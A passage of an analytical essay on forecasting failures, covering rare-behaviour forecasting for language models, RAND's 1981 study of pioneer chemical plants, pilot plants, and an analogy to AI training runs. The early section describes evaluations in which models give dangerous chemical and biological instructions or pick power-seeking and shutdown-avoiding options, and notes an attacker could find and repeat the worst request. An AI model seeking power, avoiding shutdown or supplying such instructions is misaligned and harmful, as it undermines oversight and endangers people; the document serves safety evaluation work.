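A pass rate based on one attempt per problem can also fail to show what a user could get by trying many times. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that, on one planning task, reinforcement learning raised a model's success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On mathematics, success with one attempt usually rose while success with 1,024 attempts fell. A safety team that measures only single attempts therefore can't tell whether success with many attempts is rising or falling.

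Testing can miss a rare failure that is likely to occur at least once when many people use the model. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a million requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A test of 1,000 similar requests would produce none 99.9% of the time.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from the 1,000 test requests by estimating the probability that each will produce the bad behaviour, even if it didn't in the test. Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they study how those probabilities grow as the sample gets larger.

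Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory describes how the largest values in big samples behave. Jones and colleagues use one of its standard patterns, which gives

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−s)

with c and s fitted to the ten most dangerous requests in the sample. Suppose one request in 100 has a chance of at least one in a million (10^−6) of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula makes it shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A user who found that last request and repeated it 100 times would probably succeed.

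The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the whole sample instead of using only its extreme end, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, the worse mistake for a safety team, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

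Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller test, the team generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a key word. They correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

They also looked at misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the instructions that set a model up for a particular job, such as sales or medical advice, and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice. The forecast was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the sample had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

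The method assumes that the test contains the same mix of requests that users will send. But attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the sample from past usage or a small trial release, which helps with ordinary users more than with attackers. Their tests also made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as the sample contained, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

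The model also has to stay the same, because the forecast extrapolates from a small number of uses of one finished model to a large number. A developer therefore can't use it to predict the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. Before training, the developer can collect a representative set of requests from its current product and decide what level of forecast risk would block a release. After training, the developer can make the forecast and add safeguards before general release. Jones and colleagues also propose continuing during deployment, by tracking the highest probability seen so far and using it to estimate how long the model can keep running at low risk.

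## What predicted whether new chemical plants would work

Accident reports can't show how often new plants perform poorly or which ones probably will. That requires a study that includes plants that worked. RAND, an American research organization, conducted one around 1980 for the US Department of Energy, which was preparing to subsidize plants that make fuel from coal and oil shale. Too few of those plants existed for a statistical study, so RAND collected records on 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants from 34 companies (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*).

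### How the plants performed

A plant's design capacity is the output it should reach at full rate. Companies usually plan on getting 85 to 95% of it, because maintenance takes up some of the time. Merrow and colleagues measured average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, when the routine repairs should be over. They had figures for 43 plants. The average was 72% of design capacity, 22 plants missed the usual minimum of 85%, and ten produced half or less. (Their text also puts output at about 63% in months 7 to 9, with little improvement afterwards. That doesn't fit an average of 72%, but two separate breakdowns of the sample do.)

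Shortfalls of this size can ruin a project, because the company has already paid for the whole plant. Merrow and colleagues calculated the price a hypothetical shale-oil plant would have to charge to earn a 15% return. It was less than $40 a barrel if the plant averaged 85% of design output, and more than $60 if it averaged 50%. Even if the plant recovered from a slow start, running at 30% for three years and at 90% for the next 17, the price had to be above $50. Slow starts were common. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, found that companies typically needed four or five years to fix the basic performance problems of an innovative plant.

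### Four predictors

Merrow and colleagues looked for facts about each plant that would have predicted its output, and settled on four:

output = 85.8 − 9.7S + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9P

where output is the percentage of design capacity in months 7 to 12.

| Symbol | Meaning | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| S | number of process steps with technology that nobody had used commercially | 1.7 |
| B | percentage of the heat and mass balance equations based on data from earlier plants | 54 |
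| W | engineers' rating of the difficulty of developing the waste handling, from 0 to 5 | 2.0 |
| P | 1 if the plant mainly takes in or produces solids, otherwise 0 | 0.35 |

A step here is a unit that changes the material chemically or physically, such as a reactor or a separator. The heat and mass balance equations describe how much material and energy enter and leave each step, and engineers use them to size the equipment. Without data from an earlier commercial plant, they have to calculate these flows from theory, which may be wrong.

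For a plant with two new steps, half of its balance equations based on earlier plants, a waste rating of 2, and solids to process, the predicted output is 85.8 − 19.4 + 16.5 − 8.2 − 17.9, or about 57% of design capacity. The equation had an R² of 0.90 and a typical error of about 9 points, so an actual output of 50% or 65% would not be surprising. Its predictions were within 10 points of the actual output for about three quarters of the plants, and within 20 points for all but one.

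A company can usually estimate all four quantities once it has a basic diagram of the process, long before it starts building.

The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of steps that were new or the share of the money spent on them. Merrow and colleagues attribute this to the steps forming a chain, in which the failure of any major step can stop the plant. If each new step has a 90% chance of working as designed, a plant with four new steps has a 66% chance of working, whether it has five steps altogether or twenty. In the sample, the nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design capacity, and the others averaged 66%.

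The balance equations mattered more than Merrow and colleagues had expected. New steps alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in output, and adding the balance equations raised this to 80%. The researchers suspected that this variable partly measured where in the chain the new technology was. If only the last of ten steps is new, engineers know from experience what will flow through the first nine. If the first step is new, they have to assume what comes out of it, and every later flow depends on that assumption.

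Solids plants averaged 49% of design capacity, and plants for liquids and gases averaged 84%. Only 2 of the 15 solids plants reached 85%. When each group's averages are put into the equation, the direct penalty for solids accounts for about 18 points of the 35-point gap. Another 14 points arise because engineers had earlier data for only 26% of the balance equations in solids plants, compared with 69% in the others. Small differences in new steps and waste handling more than account for the remaining 3 or so points.

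The correlation between a plant's design capacity and its performance was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence that scaling up is safe, because a large plant may be a copy of another large plant and involve no scale-up. RAND's definition of unproven technology also included big enlargements of familiar equipment, so some of the risk of scaling up may be counted as risk from new steps. Merrow and colleagues asked companies how far each plant had been scaled up from earlier units, but they don't include that factor among the measures they compare with output.

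### How far to trust the equation

Merrow and colleagues fitted the equation to 43 plants and measured its accuracy on the same 43. They chose its four measures from 26 candidates listed in their tables, and searching among so many makes the fit look better than it is. Chance can't explain all of the fit, since even an equation that used 26 columns of random numbers would on average account for only about 60% of the variation among 43 plants. But a company that applied the equation to its next plant should have expected errors larger than 9 points.

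The equation also gives odd results at the extremes. It predicts that a liquids plant with no new steps, complete data and no waste problems will produce 119% of its design capacity, which seems high, although plants do sometimes exceed their design.

The sample wasn't random either. Companies volunteered their data and chose which plants to submit, although RAND asked them not to pick a plant solely because it had gone badly. RAND wanted plants with new technology, so the 72% average is weak evidence about chemical plants in general. Firms with poor records dropped out, as did 14 plants with missing data. On average the plants had been finished for more than six years, so the engineers who rated the difficulty of waste handling presumably knew how each plant had turned out. An engineer who remembers a plant as a disaster may also remember its development as harder than it was.

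Merrow and colleagues advised companies to rely on the direction of each effect and to re-estimate its size from their own past projects. Few companies would have found that easy, because some kept no central records of their projects and many treated each failure as a special case. The study found no sign that cost estimates or performance expectations had become more realistic over about 12 years.

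### What later plants showed

The closest thing to a test on other plants comes from Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consulting firm that Merrow founded. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) draws on almost 1,300 projects with some new technology. New steps were still associated with lower output, but the size of the drop depended on the material. Output was 2.6 points lower for each new step in plants for liquids and gases, and nearly 8 points lower in plants that took in uniform solids. When the feed was a variable solid, such as mined ore or municipal waste, plants with three new steps produced less than half of what their owners had planned.

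The newer data also show that new steps lower plant performance, but the effect is smaller. The 1981 equation subtracts 9.7 points for each new step whatever the material, almost four times the newer figure for liquids and gases. RAND searched among many measures to build the equation, which may have exaggerated the effect. It had also asked for unusually innovative plants, while the newer database includes many mild innovations.

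In the RAND sample, joining proven steps in a combination that nobody had used before was only weakly related to output, and including this factor did not improve the equation. In the larger database, however, each new combination reduced output by 4.7 points and added half a month to start-up time. Merrow adds that project teams often don't regard a new combination as new technology, so they examine it less carefully.

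Teams also seem to know about these risks without budgeting enough for them. Each new step added an average of 3.1% to cost overruns, but teams raised their reserve for unexpected costs by only 0.3%. Merrow blames company politics, since a large reserve can make a project look unattractive. The RAND study had also found that managers sometimes sent back estimates they considered too high, and that the reduced versions were routinely further from the actual cost.

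None of this is an independent test, because Merrow led both studies and IPA sells advice based on a private database. Some outside support comes from Idaho National Laboratory, which reports that most of the first facilities to make biofuel from plant fibre missed their design output and that many have shut down. It blames variable raw material and trouble connecting biomass preparation to the later steps. This fits IPA's findings about solids and new combinations, but it doesn't test the equation. No outside group appears to have tried the equation on plants that weren't used to fit it. *Update and expand the Merrow report* (Bell, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2019) proposed a new study of solids because the standard one was 35 years old and limited in scope.

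### Why solids are harder

That older work followed directly from the 1981 study. In *Challenges in the scale-up of particulate processes*, Bell (2005), an engineer at DuPont, describes Merrow's results for 37 new plants from 25 companies. Plants that took in raw solids reached less than 40% of design capacity in their first year. Plants fed with refined solids did better, and plants fed with liquids and gases did best. In *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, Merrow (1986) traced the trouble mainly to physical and mechanical problems, such as moving the material and wear on the equipment, and seldom to the chemistry. Newer plants did no better than older ones.

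By 2000 the results looked better. In a sample of 508 plants, those fed with raw solids had a median output of 77% of design capacity. Bell warns that these plants may have used less new technology than the earlier ones, so it isn't clear that engineers had become better at handling solids.

According to Bell, the difficulty arises because powders, unlike liquids and gases, often don't follow the same laws in a flask and in a tank. Engineers can't scale the particles down along with the equipment, and a powder's behavior can depend on its whole history since it formed. A powder may set like a solid in a storage silo and then pour out like water. Laboratory methods hide such problems. A chemist who filters a small batch through paper and carries it to the dryer by hand gets unrealistically good results and won't discover that the wet powder blocks a conveyor.

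These difficulties also accumulate from one step to the next. Operators can't properly adjust the second step until the first one makes the right particles. Bell writes that companies allow extra start-up time for one new step but tend not to allow more for several, because they expect to solve all the problems at the same time.

### What good pilot plants had in common

In 1998 the engineer Terry McNulty compared the output of 41 new mining and inorganic chemical plants in the months after start-up with their design capacity, and found that the plants fell into four groups. Gertenbach and Cooper summarize what the plants in each group had in common.

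| Group | Plants | Output | What marked the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | over 90% within six months, nearly 100% within a year | mature technology, equipment of familiar size, thorough pilot tests of risky steps |
| 2 | 5 | about 90% after nearly two years | an early use of the process, prototype equipment, severe conditions, incomplete pilot tests or unrepresentative samples |
| 3 | 6 | about 80% after two years | very little pilot testing or important steps left out, poorly understood feed, a rushed schedule |
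| 4 | 7 | worst of the four, with three plants closed within three years | pilots run to make product and not to test the process, equipment shrunk to save money, poorly understood chemistry |

McNulty sorted the plants by result and then looked for common features. Gertenbach and Cooper don't report how many of the 23 successful plants also had a rushed schedule or prototype equipment, so the table doesn't show how likely a project with one of those features is to succeed. The pattern seems to have lasted. Hatch's *The ramp-up series* (2026) reports that the curves now cover more than 150 projects, with much the same causes of success and failure. Hatch, an engineering company, works with McNulty, so this isn't a fully independent check.

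McNulty's groups suggest that good pilot plants help. The RAND study, by contrast, found no relationship between a company's pilot facilities and how its plant performed. Missing data hampered that analysis, and there is a second problem with it. Pilots are expensive, so companies tend to build them when they can't get the design data in any other way. The plants with pilots would then be the riskier ones, and an average result could mean that the pilots had worked. (Patients who see a specialist are sicker than those who don't, for the same reason.)

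How much of the process a pilot includes also matters. Merrow's 2024 paper compares two kinds of pilot used in developing new chemical processes. An integrated pilot contains the whole process, including any streams that return to the start. A process development unit contains only the steps around the innovation. The smaller units had a median cost of $8 million, against $15 million for integrated pilots, but took almost as long from early planning to start-up (28 months compared with 29). They produced the essential design data, which is a pilot's main job, 40% of the time, compared with 70% for integrated pilots.

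Some projects need no pilot plant. Merrow mentions one that succeeded after going straight from the laboratory bench to a commercial plant 350,000 times larger. It had only two new steps and handled only liquids and gases. IPA's *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry* names four features that call for an integrated pilot plant: a long chain of linked steps, several new steps, a stream that returns to an earlier step, and a solid feed, especially a variable one. It says skipping the pilot leads to serious trouble when the number of linked steps or new steps exceeds a threshold, but it doesn't give either threshold.

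A recent plastics recycling project shows the effect the last feature can have. The chemistry worked well at the bench with simulated waste, so the company skipped the pilot plant. Halfway through the commercial project, the team learned that real waste plastic contains cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum. The process couldn't handle one of the contaminants, so the company had to stop and build a pilot plant.

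Bell thinks companies skip pilots because they don't know the statistics, they are in a hurry, and most engineers consider themselves better than average. An engineer who insists on a pilot while the rest of the team is ready to build can also look timid.

### Counterparts in a training run

None of these studies covers AI training, so this comparison is an inference. A plant at 72% produces 72% of the output it was built for. The nearest equivalent in training is compute that didn't lower the loss as expected. At Chinchilla's point on the 2022 curve, a run that ends about 0.7% above its forecast has the loss the curve predicts for 72% of its compute. A miss of 0.2%, as with Marin's Delphi, corresponds to about 90% if the loss is above forecast. By this measure, the best loss forecasts have been more accurate than the average forecast for a pioneer plant, but by less than the small percentage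 errors suggest. A loss can also come in below its forecast, as it did for Marin's first large mixture-of-experts model, whereas new plants seldom perform better than designed.

**New steps** in a plant correspond to components of the training recipe that nobody has used in a run of that size, such as a new optimizer, number format or kind of attention. Counting these components seems better than measuring how much of the recipe is new, for the same reason as in a plant. GPT-4.5's training run kept crashing because of a fault in a simple summation, which must have been a tiny part of its code. Marin's record also supports this, though it covers only three runs. Its forecasts were within 0.2% for Delphi and within 1% after the switch to mixture-of-experts.

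Like chemical plants, AI training runs can combine proven components in new ways. Kimi K2 was trained with Muon, which had worked in smaller models. The usual remedy for large attention logits had worked with other kinds of attention, but it didn't suit the kind used in Kimi K2. A list of new components might have missed this problem.

The count of new components is less definite for a training run than for a plant, where each step is a box on a diagram. A new optimizer may need its own learning-rate rule, and a developer could count them as one new component or two. Anyone using the count for a forecast would have to decide how to count before the run. The components also all act on the same parameters instead of forming a chain, so two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together, which a simple count doesn't capture.

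**Balance equations.** A training run also depends on quantities that the developer measures or assumes: the size of the attention logits, the size of the gradients compared with Adam's constant ε, the critical batch size, the value of repeated text and the rate of hardware failures. A developer could list these quantities and note the largest run in which it measured each one. Merrow recommends that chemical project teams make a similar list of missing data, noting who will supply each item and when. Wortsman and colleagues used the size of the attention logits to forecast that a run would diverge.

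The comparison is inexact because the RAND study counted an equation as known only if its data came from an earlier commercial plant, not a pilot. The strict equivalent in AI training would be data from an earlier full-size run. By that standard, Delphi's developers knew little about a run 300 times larger than their trials, yet they forecast its loss almost exactly. Small runs therefore seem more useful for forecasting training, at least for loss, than pilot data were for forecasting how the plants in the RAND study would perform.

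Pretraining text behaves more like a liquid feedstock than a solid one. A developer can draw the small model's text from the same collection as the large one's, and storing or moving a token doesn't change it. The feed starts to vary when the large run has to repeat text or the team changes the mixture partway through. It varies most in reinforcement learning, where the same problems are hard for a small model and easy for a large one, and where each model learns from its own attempts. The forecasts fit this pattern. Developers have extended pretraining curves by a factor of 300, but the most careful forecasts for reinforcement learning reached only two or three times beyond their data. The difference could have other causes, such as pretraining loss being a smoother measure than a pass rate.

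Waste handling has no good counterpart, and it would be a mistake to invent one.

Some companies in McNulty's fourth group ran their pilot plants to make product, so they learned little about the process from them. Developers that release their small models have a similar reason to train them to be useful rather than as trials. Meta's Llama 2 models had different ratios of tokens to parameters, and their loss curves don't line up.

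### Where the comparison breaks down

Trials are far cheaper in training. An integrated pilot takes more than two years to plan, build and start, and a company usually builds one. Lourie and colleagues trained models with hundreds of different settings at each of several sizes. With four new components, a developer can test all 16 combinations of old and new in small models and see which ones interfere with each other. No chemical company could build 16 pilots. (The number doubles with each component, so ten would need 1,024 runs, and a problem that appears only in large models would escape all of them.)

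Developers can also copy a run and measure almost anything inside it. If the loss jumps, they can go back to a checkpoint and change one setting, whereas the owner of a plant that doesn't work has to rebuild part of it. IPA warns process companies against the software industry's habit of releasing a product and fixing it later, because every such attempt in its database ended in very expensive repairs or worse. AI training falls between software and chemical plants. A developer can fix a fault in the code overnight but can't recover the compute already used, and a poor choice of architecture lasts for the whole run.

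In another way, developers are worse off, because they rarely repeat a design. A chemical company that wants to double its output can build the same plant again. Bell gives the example of Intel, which copies its chip factories down to the colour of the paint. According to the RAND study, a second plant should run much better than the first if the company waits for the first plant's results and doesn't try to improve the design. A developer that wants more output from a model copies the finished file, so it has no reason to repeat a full-size run unless something about it is new. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Nearly every large run is therefore like a pioneer plant, and developers have few results from repeated designs to compare with the 94% that RAND found for plants without new steps.

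A proper test of the comparison would need a few dozen large runs from several developers, including runs they abandoned. Someone would have to count each run's new components and forecast its loss before it began. The public record is much too small for that. Most published forecasts appeared together with their results, and companies seldom describe failed runs in detail.

Chemical companies were as secretive as AI developers, but they gave RAND confidential data under nondisclosure agreements, and RAND published only results that couldn't identify a plant. Each company spent about six months and $10,000 per plant gathering the records. AI developers already log their runs in far more detail, so gathering the records would probably be easier for them. They would still have to admit their failures to an outsider, though, and several companies RAND approached declined because they considered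 the data too sensitive.
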